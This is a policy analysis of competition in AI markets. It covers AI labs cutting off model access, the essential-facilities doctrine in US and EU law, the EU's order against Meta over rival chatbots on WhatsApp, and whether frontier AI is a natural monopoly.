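| Microsoft's software prices for rival clouds | Raising the price of an input | The CMA found higher prices in some cases, but did not rule that they were illegal |
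| Anthropic and Windsurf | Withholding models | Anthropic confirmed the cut-off; harm to competition is unproven |
| OpenAI and Cursor | Withholding models | OpenAI announced the cut-off; its motive and effect are disputed or unknown |
| Arm's processor designs | Worse access to an input | The FTC is reportedly investigating |
| Nvidia and Hugging Face | Steering developers to Nvidia's chips | The US Department of Justice is inquiring; European regulators are examining Nvidia's promises |

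The FTC's broad investigation of Microsoft also covers AI. None of these open investigations is evidence that a company broke the law.

The Arm case concerns an input, the designs for the central processors that work alongside AI chips. Arm licenses these designs and has begun to compete with its customers in data-centre chips. The FTC is reportedly looking at whether Arm is using its control of the designs to gain an advantage over them.

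Nvidia's incentive to use Hugging Face to shut out rival chipmakers is easier to establish than its ability to do so. Hugging Face's revenue is so small that even if favouring Nvidia's chips drove away every paying customer, a slight increase in chip sales would cover the loss. Nvidia's ability is less clear because developers might simply get their models from another site. Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open to other companies' chips, and regulators will have to decide how much to rely on that promise.

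Hugging Face is also too small to trigger an automatic EU review, which normally requires at least two of the companies to have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU. Nvidia has challenged the Commission's review of an earlier purchase that was also below the threshold, that of the Israeli startup Run:ai, and an EU court is due to rule in December 2026. The ruling could affect how easily the Commission can review purchases of small but strategically placed AI companies.

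### What outsiders can track

An observer without legal powers to demand documents could still collect useful evidence:

- **Access on release day.** For each major model, record which applications and clouds have it immediately and how long the others wait. Windsurf's missing access to Claude 4 was visible before Anthropic cut off the older models.
- **Service quality.** Send the same requests through a lab's own application, its API and each cloud that sells the model. Record the typical and slowest response times, errors, length limits and missing features, and repeat the test for months.
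- **The gap between retail and access prices.** Compare the price of a lab's subscription with what a competing developer would pay for the same use through the API. If an average user of a $20 coding subscription consumes $30 of tokens at API prices, a competitor paying those prices can't match it without a loss.
- **The timing of restrictions.** Note how much warning customers get, whether a merger or a competing product came just before, and whether access returns when the owner changes.
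- **Where customers go.** Survey users before and after a cut-off. The share who move to the supplier's own product is the figure that the incentive calculation needs. Cursor's users could provide such a test.

Besanson proposes a version of the service-quality test. He warns that some differences between a lab's application and its API will be legitimate, because the application may add its own instructions, web search or stored answers. Changes over time are therefore more informative than a single comparison. If responses slow from two seconds to four in both the application and the API, the likely cause is a shortage of computing capacity. If only the API slows, the lab may be giving its own users priority.

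Outsiders have almost no way to detect misuse of confidential information. They can check whether a cloud company publishes rules barring its model developers from customers' data, but only an investigator with access to the company's records can check whether employees follow those rules.

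## Applying the essential-facilities test to AI inputs

A company that would gain by cutting off a competitor is usually free to do so, because the law lets businesses choose their customers. Under an exception called the essential-facilities doctrine, a court can order the owner of an input to share it with competitors who can neither do without it nor build their own.

### The American cases

The essential-facilities doctrine goes back to the Supreme Court's 1912 decision in the Terminal Railroad case. Twenty-four rail lines met in St. Louis, and a group of railroads had bought the bridges, the ferry company and the terminals. Other railroads couldn't cross the Mississippi there or reach the city's factories without the group's permission. The Court let the group keep what it owned, on condition that any other railroad could become a joint owner or use the facilities on equal terms.

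The Otter Tail case of 1973 concerned transmission lines owned by a single company, Otter Tail Power, which supplied electricity to hundreds of small towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some of the towns decided to run their own local networks, the company refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry power they bought elsewhere. The Supreme Court ruled that the company had illegally used its transmission lines to protect its monopoly over local supply.

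A federal appeals court set out the test that American lawyers still use in MCI v. AT&T (1983). MCI sold long-distance services and needed AT&T's local networks to reach its customers' phones. To win, a competitor has to show that:

1. a monopolist controls the essential facility;
2. the competitor can't practically or reasonably duplicate it;
3. the monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it;
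4. the monopolist could feasibly provide it.

MCI could not duplicate millions of local lines, and AT&T had no good technical reason to refuse the connections, so the court upheld the verdict against AT&T on this point.

The Supreme Court has never adopted this test. In Trinko (2004), a customer accused the phone company Verizon of deliberately giving rivals poor access to its local network. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Court that it saw no need to recognise or reject the test. The test would not have helped the customer anyway, because telecommunications regulators could already order access. Scalia also warned that forced sharing may discourage investment, that judges are badly placed to set prices, and that negotiations between rivals can turn into collusion.

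Trinko left some room for claims against a company that stops supplying a rival. In the earlier Aspen Skiing case, the larger ski company had ended a joint ticket that made money for both sides, which suggested it was giving up profit to weaken its rival. Verizon, the defendant in Trinko, had never voluntarily sold the services in dispute. Lower courts still apply the MCI test, but plaintiffs seldom win.

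### From Magill to Android Auto

European courts have been more willing to order access. In Magill (1995), broadcasters in Ireland and Britain each published a guide to their own programmes and refused to license their listings to a company that wanted to print a combined weekly guide. The Court of Justice upheld an order requiring the broadcasters to license the listings, because their refusal blocked a new product that consumers wanted.

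Bronner (1998) made such orders much harder to get. The publisher of an Austrian newspaper with 3.6 percent of national circulation wanted to use the home-delivery network of Mediaprint, whose papers had 46.8 percent. The court said access had to be indispensable, and the publisher could use the post or sell through shops instead. It had to show that a second network would be uneconomic even for a paper with a circulation like Mediaprint's, not just for one of its own size.

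IMS Health (2004) concerned a copyrighted map that divided Germany into 1,860 zones for reporting drug sales. The court confirmed that a company seeking a licence must plan to do more than copy the owner's product. In the Microsoft case of 2007, a lower EU court relaxed this condition. Rivals needed technical information from Microsoft to make their server software work well with Windows, and the court held it was enough that Microsoft's refusal to supply it limited technical development.

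The Android Auto judgment of February 2025 concerned Google's refusal to make Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen, work with an app for finding and booking charging points for electric cars. The Court of Justice held that access doesn't have to be indispensable if the owner developed the platform for other companies to use. Google could still refuse if access would threaten the platform's security or be technically impossible. Otherwise, it had to do the necessary work within a reasonable time and could ask for a fair payment.

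### The Commission's 2026 guidelines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty*, adopted on 3 September 2026, turn this distinction into enforcement policy. They apply from 30 days after their official publication on 9 September, according to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*.

The Commission uses the term "refusal to supply" only when a dominant company developed an input solely for its own use and won't share it. It must then show two things:

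- The input is indispensable. The rival can't realistically reproduce it or get an equivalent elsewhere, and needs it to enter the market or remain viable there.
- The refusal could eliminate all effective competition from that rival.

An input is normally not indispensable if an alternative exists, even a worse one. But a refusal to supply can meet the second condition even if the rival would survive in a small niche. If the input is intellectual property, the refusal must generally also limit technical development, for example by blocking a new product.

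Other limits on access count as access restrictions, a broader category that doesn't require the input to be indispensable. The Commission must still show that the company departed from normal competition and that its conduct could exclude rivals. One example is cutting off an existing customer that competes with the company downstream, provided the customer has followed normal commercial practice. Another is closing off an input the company developed for others to use. Unfair terms and deliberate delay can also count.

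The choice of category may therefore decide a case. Freshfields, a law firm, argues that the guidelines are meant to make it easier for the Commission to intervene and are not a neutral summary of the case law. The guidelines do not bind the EU courts, so a company can still ask judges to apply the stricter Bronner conditions.

### Five AI inputs

This table applies the MCI elements to five inputs that an AI company might need from a competitor.

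| Input | Who controls it? | Can rivals reproduce it? | Has an owner refused access? | Is sharing feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC makes them | Google and Amazon design their own, but still need TSMC | No authority has found that Nvidia refused a rival | When supply is short, only by taking chips from other buyers |
| Large computing clusters | Five companies own about 71 percent of AI compute | Yes, with enough money, power and time | Little public evidence; several owners rent to competing labs | Only if capacity is idle or another user gives it up |
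| Access to a frontier model | The lab that developed it | Several labs have comparable models | Yes, Anthropic to Windsurf and OpenAI to Cursor | Yes, through an API, if the lab has enough compute |
| Training data | Many owners, but Google has by far the most search data | Web text, yes; Google's search logs, no | Google declined to supply OpenAI with search results | Yes, with privacy safeguards |
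| Distribution platform | The owners of phone systems, office software and messaging apps | Rarely, because people use the apps their contacts use | Yes, Meta on WhatsApp | Yes, if the platform already serves other companies |

Denial is the hardest element to prove for chips. Nvidia earns its money by selling to companies that build AI models, and no authority has found that it refused to sell to a rival. American export controls stop Chinese labs from buying some of its chips, but the doctrine can't override those controls. TSMC is more like the bridges at St. Louis, since Nvidia and its main rivals all depend on it. But TSMC sells no AI chips or models of its own, so it has little reason to favour one customer over another.

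Under Bronner, a small lab that wanted to use part of a large computing cluster would have to show that even a company as large as the cluster's owner couldn't afford to build a second one. That would be hard, because several companies have built one. The lab's best argument is that building a cluster takes too long, since the Commission treats time as relevant to whether a rival can reproduce an input. If a cluster takes two years to build and labs release better models every few months, a lab without one could fall far behind before its own was ready. Even then, it would have to show that it couldn't rent elsewhere.

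Labs have refused access to frontier models more clearly than access to any other input, but the essential-facilities test applies only if the lab is a monopolist or dominant. Anthropic has about a third of the market by one measure and about two-thirds by another, so whether it meets that condition could depend on how an authority defines the market and measures shares.

If a lab were dominant, European law would treat its API differently from its model's weights (the trained parameters). A lab offers an API for others to use, so cutting off a coding tool that competes with its own could be an access restriction. A lab that has never shared its weights developed them for its own use, so anyone seeking a copy would have to meet the Bronner conditions. OpenAI could argue that Cursor's new owner had not followed normal commercial practice, since OpenAI's stated reason for ending supply to Cursor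 was that Musk's companies had broken agreements with it.

This difference could discourage openness, because a lab that keeps its best model for its own products has more legal protection than a lab that sells access and later withdraws it. The effect is probably small for most models, because selling access brings in a lot of revenue, but it could matter when a lab is deciding whether to release an unusually strong one.

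Among training data, Google's search logs come closest to an essential facility, because rivals can't collect anything comparable in a reasonable time. But the logs matter far more to a search engine than to a base language model. A US court ordered Google to share some of this data to undo the effects of illegal contracts, so the court didn't have to find that the data was an essential facility.

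The choice of legal test matters a lot for distribution platforms. A messaging app is unlikely to be indispensable to a chatbot company, because the company can reach people through its own app or website. But if the Android Auto rule applies, the company doesn't have to show that the messaging app is indispensable.

### The dispute over WhatsApp

In March 2025, Meta added its own assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp. Other companies could offer assistants there through the WhatsApp Business API, which connects a company's systems to the messaging service. ChatGPT and two smaller assistants, Luzia and Poke, used the API.

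On 15 October 2025, Meta changed the API's terms to ban companies whose main service on WhatsApp was an AI assistant. The ban applied immediately to new assistants, while existing ones had until 15 January 2026 to leave. A shop could still use a chatbot to answer its customers, and Meta AI was not affected.

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, was already investigating how Meta had built its assistant into WhatsApp, and in November it extended the case to the new terms. Its interim decision of 22 December (AGCM, 2025) sets out both sides' arguments.

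Meta argued that WhatsApp was a marginal channel for chatbots. The main chatbots had their own apps, and ChatGPT and Gemini accounted for 98 percent of web traffic to AI chatbots. Meta said that even Luzia's users mostly reached it through its own app. This is good evidence that a chatbot can succeed without WhatsApp. But all other chatbots together had only 2 percent of the web traffic, which is a reason to protect WhatsApp as another route to users.

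Meta also said that it had designed the API for businesses to talk to their customers, and that chatbots had caused interruptions even at low levels of use. OpenAI replied that it had only a few million weekly users on WhatsApp, out of more than 2 billion, and that it answered them on its own systems. It had offered to contribute staff or money. According to OpenAI, Meta responded that the issue concerned strategic priorities, not commercial ones.

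Meta's technical evidence is confidential, so we can't judge how serious the interruptions were. But OpenAI's offer weakens the argument that Meta had to ban assistants altogether, because Meta could have tried limiting their traffic or charging for the extra capacity first.

The Italian Competition Authority (AGCM) found that Meta was dominant in consumer messaging apps. WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger together had between 60 and 70 percent of monthly users in the EU. The authority ordered Meta to suspend its new terms during the investigation. Its *A576* (2025) explains that the terms could restrict access to the chatbot market and cause serious, irreparable harm before the case ended.

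The European Commission had opened its own investigation on 4 December 2025, covering the rest of the European Economic Area. According to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*, the Commission sent Meta formal objections in February 2026, Meta let rival assistants back in for a fee on 4 March, and the Commission objected in April that the fee had the same effect as the ban. Meta offered a month of free access in May, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

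On 9 June, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore access to WhatsApp within five working days, free of charge and on the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025. It was only the second time the Commission had used its current power to impose interim measures. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) says Meta appeared to have closed infrastructure it had developed for other companies and previously opened to them. That description follows Android Auto rather than Bronner.

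Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, argued in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the market could tip towards one company before a normal investigation ended. She also said that the interim order only required Meta to resume what it had been doing by choice. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first.

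*EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) quotes Meta's complaint that the order was "regulatory overreach" because it would give some of the world's largest companies free use of a product that European businesses pay for. The complaint has some force for OpenAI, but much less for a start-up such as Poke. The Commission could have let Meta charge larger companies, but it would then have had to decide on a fair price.

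Italy closed its case in June because the EU investigation had expanded to cover Italy, according to MLex's *Italy drops Meta AI probe; EU takes over case* (2026). Slaughter and May, which represents Meta, says its client appealed to the EU's General Court in August. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission, in its full decision, rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban, and that the fee restored real access. The Commission has not yet made a final decision on whether Meta broke the law.

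Lawyers disagree about what the Commission will have to prove. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* says a decisive question will be whether access is indispensable. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance* argues that the Android Auto ruling clearly applies because Meta built the API for other companies. The second view seems stronger. Meta can reply that it built the API for shops and airlines rather than for AI assistants, but Google lost even though it, too, had opened Android Auto only to certain kinds of app.

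The interim order against Meta is less secure. Steptoe notes that the Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health in 2001, and a court suspended them within months because it doubted the legal reasoning and the claim of irreparable harm. But that order required IMS to license something it had kept to itself, while Meta only has to restore access it used to give.

An American court would probably not have ordered access. Assistants can reach users without WhatsApp, so their developers would struggle to prove the second MCI element. Aspen would also be of limited help, because Meta had been providing access for free and didn't obviously lose any profit by ending it.

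### Objections to compelled access

Forced sharing could weaken the incentive to invest. Suppose a lab could build a $10 billion model with a 50 percent chance of success, and would earn $24 billion if it succeeded. The expected revenue is $12 billion, so the investment is worthwhile. If the lab expects a sharing order to cut those earnings to $18 billion, the expected revenue falls to $9 billion and the lab won't build the model. The Commission recognises this problem in its guidelines, and adds that competitors may also stop developing alternatives if they can use the dominant company's input.

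Delaying access to give the owner time to recover its investment doesn't work well for frontier models. The price of a given level of capability falls so fast that a model a lab had to share after a year would sell for only about 29 percent of its original price. The lab would lose little by sharing it, but rivals would also gain little, because they could probably get an equally good open-weight model.

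The objection is weaker when the input is a by-product of another business. Broadcasters would have drawn up their schedules whether or not they could keep the listings to themselves, and Google would still collect clicks if it had to share some of them. It is also weaker for a platform such as WhatsApp, which Meta bought and expanded long before it had an AI assistant to protect.

Setting a price is harder. Suppose a lab sells an AI assistant for $8 per unit of use. Running the model costs $2 and the rest of the application costs $1, which leaves $5 to cover training and profit. If rivals can use the model for $2, a rival with the same application costs can sell its assistant for $3, and the lab can't recover the cost of training. If rivals pay $7, the lab loses nothing, but a rival can undercut the lab only if the rest of its application costs less than $1, so customers save very little.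 A court would have to choose a price between $2 and $7. To choose well, it would need to know how much the lab had to earn to keep training new models.

The Commission avoided this calculation in the WhatsApp case by returning to Meta's old terms. That is only possible when the owner has supplied the input before and the old price still makes sense. If chatbot traffic on WhatsApp grew a hundredfold, free access might no longer be reasonable.

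If a cloud company's compute is already fully in use, ordering it to supply a rival lab also means taking compute from other customers or from the company's own researchers. Data don't have this problem, because Google can share a search log and still use it. An authority could let existing contracts run and require the cloud company to offer new capacity to everyone on equal terms, but a rival might then have to wait a year or more.

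Security is the strongest objection to forcing a lab to share its weights. A lab can cut off an API customer that misuses a model, but it can't take back weights that someone has copied. Even API access can be dangerous if a model is very good at finding security flaws, as Claude Mythos Preview was. Under the Android Auto judgment, a platform owner can refuse access that would threaten the platform's security, but the wording doesn't clearly cover harm to the public. An authority could accept a wider security defence if the lab applied the same published conditions to all its partners, including its own investors.

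### Regulating AI inputs like utilities

A permanent regulator can handle many of these problems more easily than a court. It can approve a facility's prices, update the rules as conditions change, and require the owner to serve everyone on equal terms. Otter Tail's refusal to carry other suppliers' power led to years of litigation, but in 1996 the US electricity regulator ordered utilities across the country to open their transmission lines at published rates.

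A utility regulator usually sets a price that covers the owner's costs and a fair return on its investment. For a computing cluster, the calculation would be:

hourly price = (annual depreciation + return on capital + running costs) / hours sold in a year

Suppose each chip costs $50,000, including its share of the building, and runs for 7,000 paid hours a year. The regulator allows a 10 percent annual return, or $5,000, and running costs are $3,500 a year. If the chip lasts four years, depreciation is $12,500 a year and the price is $3.00 an hour. If it lasts six years, depreciation is about $8,300 a year and the price is about $2.40. The regulator would have to guess how soon better chips will make this one obsolete, and a mistake of two years would change the price by about a fifth.

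Hovenkamp (2026), in *When Are Internet Platforms “Winner Take All”?*, notes that price regulation led utilities to overinvest and weakened their incentives to innovate. Such regulation made most sense for natural monopolies, where one company could serve the whole market more cheaply than two. He also disputes the Commission's statement that winner-takes-all markets are becoming more common, and says its guidelines contain no data to support it. The sale of frontier models does not look like a natural monopoly in late 2026, since several labs compete closely even though each has to pay for its own training.

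Rules on equal access may work better than price regulation. On 16 July 2026, the Commission used the Digital Markets Act to require Google to give competing AI assistants the same access to Android features as its own. Google has until 1 August 2027 to make most of the changes, according to Hausfeld. Under the Act, the Commission doesn't have to prove that each feature is indispensable, and outsiders can check whether a rival assistant can do what Gemini does.

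Equal treatment is harder to enforce when the owner charges for access. A cloud company could charge both its own lab and a competing lab $10 an hour for chips that cost $3 to provide. Its own lab's payment would stay within the company, while the competitor would bear the full $10 as an expense. A regulator would still have to examine prices or make the company separate its cloud business from its lab.

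### A yes or no about one input

The essential-facilities test is a poor measure of how much control a company has because it only determines, yes or no, whether one rival needs one input badly enough for the law to intervene. If rivals can build or rent their own compute, the result is "no" for a company with a quarter of the world's compute and for a company with 1 percent. The test would not record a rise from 10 to 25 percent, even if the larger share made the company pivotal.

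The result of the test also depends on facts that have little to do with control. WhatsApp has the same number of users whether Meta built its API for other companies or only for itself, but European law may require Meta to give access in one case and not the other. The test also requires that access has been denied, so a company that supplies all its rivals today doesn't meet it, even if it could cut them off next month.

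The evidence behind the test's answer is more useful than the answer itself, because much of it is a matter of degree. For each input, a researcher could estimate how long a rival would need to replace it, what that would cost and how much business the rival would lose in the meantime. The results might differ a lot between rivals. Losing access to WhatsApp would barely affect ChatGPT, which has a popular app of its own, but it could badly hurt Poke, which works inside messaging apps.

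## Judging whether a high share means lasting power

Anthropic's share of its combined revenue with OpenAI rose from 30 to 62 percent in the first eight months of 2026. A lab that gains a lead that quickly may lose it just as quickly. How hard future leaders will be to overtake depends largely on the cost of building and running a competing model.

### Why the market might end up with few labs

Vipra and Korinek (2024), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, divide a lab's costs into three parts: training the model before selling anything, a smaller fixed cost to adapt it to each use, and a small cost for every request. They cite estimates of $100 million for training GPT-4 and $630 million for Google's first Gemini model. As a lab gains users, it spreads the training cost over more requests, so its average cost falls.

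The same model can edit text, plan a holiday and check computer code. A lab that sells one of these services can therefore add another cheaply, which economists call an economy of scope. A company that offers only one has to recover the whole cost of training from it. The need for skilled researchers and large datasets is a further obstacle for newcomers.

Training costs at the frontier had grown about 3.1-fold a year for 15 years. At that rate, a cost of $630 million in 2023 would reach nearly $19 billion in 2026 and more than $500 billion in 2029, which few companies could pay. Vipra and Korinek expected concentration only at the frontier, with intense competition behind it. The abstract of a later version, *Concentrating Intelligence*, describes competition among the leaders as fierce and concentration as a future possibility.

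A February 2024 ranking of seven AI labs shows how hard it is to predict who will lead. OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored about 90 on a common test of knowledge, and no other lab scored above 82. Anthropic came sixth, but by 2026 it was earning more than OpenAI. Inflection came fourth, and Microsoft hired most of its team in March 2024.

### The test for natural monopoly

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve all of it more cheaply than two or more could. If C is the cost of producing a given quantity, the condition for two firms is

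C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on training and $1 on each unit it serves, and buyers want 20 billion units a year. One lab can serve them for $30 billion. Two labs that split the market together spend $40 billion, because each has to train its own model, so the market is a natural monopoly.

High fixed costs don't always lead to this result. If a lab's cost per unit rises to $2.50 after its first 10 billion units, perhaps because it has outgrown its best sites, one lab spends $45 billion, while two together still spend $40 billion. Two labs are cheaper here only because the extra cost comes from the lab's own size. A worldwide chip shortage raises costs however many labs share the work, so it doesn't make two labs cheaper than one.

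### The case against natural monopoly

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an essay in the Minnesota Law Review, replies to scholars who want the government to consider regulating AI companies like utilities. It argues that training costs are small compared with the size of the market. Its rough figures for OpenAI are $1 billion to train GPT-5, $5 billion a year to serve users and $13 billion of revenue in 2025.

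With those figures, one lab could serve OpenAI's customers for $6 billion and two could do it for $7 billion. That still meets the definition of a natural monopoly, but the second lab adds only 17 percent to the total cost, and customers could easily gain more than that from competition. The $1 billion is the weak part of this estimate because it covers only one model. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. If $5 billion went to serving users, the other $11 billion paid for research and training, and a second lab with the same programme would raise the total by 69 percent. Not all of the extra spending would be wasted, since the two labs may try different ideas.

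Goldstein and Salib's second argument is that a company can follow the leaders cheaply. They cite a 2024 estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability halves every eight months. DeepSeek's V3 outperformed GPT-4, though its training run cost just over $5 million and GPT-4's cost more than $100 million. Critics point out that the $5 million excludes the cost of the research behind V3. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI had research costs too, and that other companies can now repeat the work without paying for that research.

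They compare this to a world in which the cost of laying railway track halved every eight months, so that a second railway could soon compete with the first. The comparison works for a fixed level of capability, but followers have to keep up with a frontier that moves. Suppose a frontier model costs $10 billion to train today and both trends continue, with frontier costs growing 3.1-fold a year. This table shows what a follower would have to spend:

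| Follower's target | Cost today | Cost a year from now |
|---|---|---|
| The frontier of six months earlier | $3.4 billion | $10.5 billion |
| The frontier of a year earlier | $1.1 billion | $3.5 billion |

Following the frontier costs much less than leading it, but the cost of staying the same distance behind rises as fast as the cost of leading. The number of followers could therefore shrink unless revenue grows as quickly. Revenue has kept up so far, at least for the leaders, since OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue grew 3.5-fold in eight months.

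The essay's claim that open models trail by about six months also rests on a 2024 source, but it has held up well. In September 2026, Mozilla estimated the gap at about four months. A short gap limits how long a leader can overcharge for a new ability if customers are willing to switch and companies keep releasing strong open models.

Goldstein and Salib's third argument is that user data no longer drives progress. Labs now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that succeeded, so the scarce resource is well-designed problems. Testimony in the Google search case that several companies did not train their base models on user data supports this argument. But a leading lab could benefit from a different feedback loop, one that needs no users, if it uses its best model to help build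 the next one.

They also argue that AI products differ enough for several to survive, because some people prefer Claude's manner and others ChatGPT's. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) tested consumers' preferences in *Competition in Generative AI*, using card payments by 174 million Americans. Only 20 to 45 percent of a provider's subscribers stayed for a year, and switching rose around major releases. Subscribers were very sensitive to price and saw the services as increasingly close substitutes. These findings weaken the argument that product differences will let several providers survive, but they support the conclusion that labs have little power over consumers today. Developers seem to have stronger preferences, since Demirer and colleagues found that no single model dominated across uses.

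Finally, Goldstein and Salib argue that some market power may be useful. They draw on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, in which innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to make them improve but can still profit from doing so. A lead of a few months might provide that balance, so Goldstein and Salib would leave even a natural monopoly in AI alone for now. But they don't say how an authority would tell when a lead had become too long. They also exclude chips, cloud computing and vertical integration from their analysis, though they accept that the chip and cloud markets look more concentrated than the market for models.

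### What falling prices can show

The evidence of competition among models is strong. Demirer and colleagues documented rapid growth in the number of models and developers, falling prices, and frequent turnover among the leaders. The OECD's 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 language model developers in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Its quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 percent over the same period.

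The OECD also tracks which developers offer the best performance available at some price. Their number rose from two to eight in three years, and each typically stayed in this group for only a few months. The measure includes cheap models as well as the most capable ones, so the eight developers may not all compete at the top.

We would also expect falling prices in the early stages of a natural monopoly. If two labs sell nearly identical products, each will cut its price towards the cost of inference, and neither will recover what it spent on training. One may then leave the market. We therefore can't tell from current prices whether the competition will last. Knowing which labs can pay for their next model out of their earnings would be more informative.

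Labs may be under pressure from both falling prices and rising costs. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that the effective price businesses pay for tokens fell 41 percent between March and September 2026. Some of that drop could come from customers choosing cheaper models. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, notes that the cost of renting chips rose in 2026.

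Suppose a lab charges $10 for output that costs $4 of compute, a 60 percent margin. If its price then falls 41 percent and chip rents rise 30 percent, it charges $5.90 for output that costs $5.20, and the margin drops to 12 percent. To restore the old margin, the lab would have to get about 2.2 times as much output from each hour of chip time. If it can't, much of what customers pay goes to the owners of the chips.

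### Why a wide margin can mislead

The price-cost margin is a more direct measure of power over price than market share, but *The Enigmas of Monopoly Power* (Hovenkamp 2025) gives several reasons for caution. One study found that American manufacturers charged on average 40 to 50 percent more than the cost of an extra unit, a margin of about 29 to 33 percent of the price, and they can't all be monopolists. A margin can also widen because costs fell. And several firms in one market can all have wide margins, because they collude or because each avoids competing hard, so a wide margin doesn't show that any one of them controls the market.

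Large development costs make the problem worse. Suppose a lab spends $6 billion to train a model, pays $4 to serve each unit and sells a billion units a year. If the model stays competitive for a year, the lab has to charge $10 to break even, a margin of 60 percent. If rivals make the model obsolete in six months, the lab sells half as many units and has to charge $16, a margin of 75 percent. Faster competition has raised the margin the lab needs to break even, but an official who looked only at the margin might conclude that competition had weakened.

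Any division of training and research costs among today's units is partly arbitrary, because a lab is always working on the next model and some of its research will benefit models it hasn't planned yet. Adding training to the cost of each unit would help if the lab trained one model and stopped. Hovenkamp's 2026 article on digital products concludes that there is no workable way to include fixed development costs for a product that is still evolving.

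Data on companies entering, growing and closing can help show whether a high share means lasting power. *Quantifying Market Power and Business Dynamism in the Macroeconomy* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Mongey, 2026) combines such data with margins and costs for the whole American economy to separate the effects of technology from those of having fewer potential competitors. The same approach could work for AI. Wide margins would suggest that labs are recovering development costs if new competitors were steadily entering, but would be a reason to suspect market power if none had entered for several years.

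Hovenkamp recommends requiring higher market shares in digital cases, checking that those shares last, and looking for other evidence that connects them to market power. In the 2025 Meta case, the judge observed that the U.S. Supreme Court had never found monopoly power below a 75 percent share. Even if OpenAI were the only other seller, Anthropic's share of revenue would be between 55 and 63 percent, depending on how OpenAI counts sales through its partners. Anthropic has also led for less than a year, so it would not meet the standard. But this approach tests for a single dominant firm, so it would miss three labs that shared the market for decades without competing much.

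Hovenkamp's case for caution also depends on rivals being able to expand. If a social network drives users away, a competitor can sign them up at almost no cost, so he would make a plaintiff prove that rivals lack capacity. AI labs need scarce chips to serve more users, so the same market share may indicate more power in AI than in social media.

### A dashboard of six indices

Aoki (2026), in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, proposes a dashboard instead of a single number. Aoki, of the Japan Fair Trade Commission and Hitotsubashi University, lists six indices and would give them different weights for different technologies and at different times. The table suggests how an outsider could fill them for frontier AI:

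| Index | Possible measure | Are public data good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | Margins, and how long high shares last | Partly; few labs publish accounts, and none gives the full cost of each model |
| Entry and scaling | New developers, and how many reach large revenue | Yes for entry, partly for scaling |
| Innovation | Test scores and quality-adjusted prices | Yes |
| Market mobility | How often the leading labs change places | Yes for capability, partly for revenue |
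| Switching | Share of customers who leave each year | Partly; card data cover consumers but not business contracts |
| Access to strategic inputs | Who gets new chips, when and on what terms | Mostly no; outsiders can estimate the number of chips but seldom see the terms |

Outsiders can most easily measure entry, innovation and mobility, which are also the indices that make the market look most competitive. The data are worst for access to inputs, where the danger seems greatest. A dashboard built only from public sources would therefore probably understate the danger.

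The six results in the dashboard are better reported separately, because a combined score would depend on how they are weighted. Suppose a market scores 5, 8, 9, 8, 6 and 2 out of 10 for openness, in the order of the table. With equal weights, the combined score is 6.3, and the market looks more open than closed. If access to inputs counts for half of the total and the other indices for a tenth each, the score falls to 4.6, and the market looks more closed than open.

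### Rivalry among models, concentration beneath them

The OECD finds real competition among models, but expects the risks in the rest of the supply chain to grow. It cites estimates that in 2023 three companies had 74 percent of the global cloud market and Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. The OECD also warns that cheaper tokens don't always make AI cheaper to use, because agents use far more tokens per task.

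Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, reach a similar view for the European think tank cep. In March 2024, they had warned that high fixed costs and network effects threatened competition. Two years later, they found the market for models notably more competitive than they had expected, but still considered compute the worst bottleneck. They note that an antitrust investigation often takes three to five years, during which the leading lab could change several times, and recommend monthly market assessments.

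*Generative AI* (2026), a report that the technology trade association CCIA commissioned from the consultancy RBB Economics, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It covers the whole supply chain, finds the evidence "consistent with effective competition", and favours vigilance over broad regulation in advance. It cites sharply falling prices, frequent changes in which companies lead, and start-ups that win most new revenue from applications. These facts agree with the OECD's findings on models, but they reveal little about inputs, because a start-up can win a customer from Microsoft and still pay Microsoft for the computing.

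In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026), a senior fellow at Mozilla, builds four scenarios rather than predicting one outcome. The scenarios differ in how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one.

| | Little capital needed | A lot of capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Models are interchangeable** | Generic AI: applications and distribution capture the value | Brent Crude AI: infrastructure captures the value |
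| **Models are not interchangeable** | Specialized Frontiers: companies with their own data lead in particular fields | Big AI: a few labs and large technology companies earn oligopoly profits |

According to Gahntz, only the Big AI scenario would justify the leading labs' valuations, but providers of chips and compute win in all four scenarios. The claim about providers may be too strong. In the Generic AI scenario, the cost of training and running models falls sharply, so chipmakers could lose sales unless people used AI much more.

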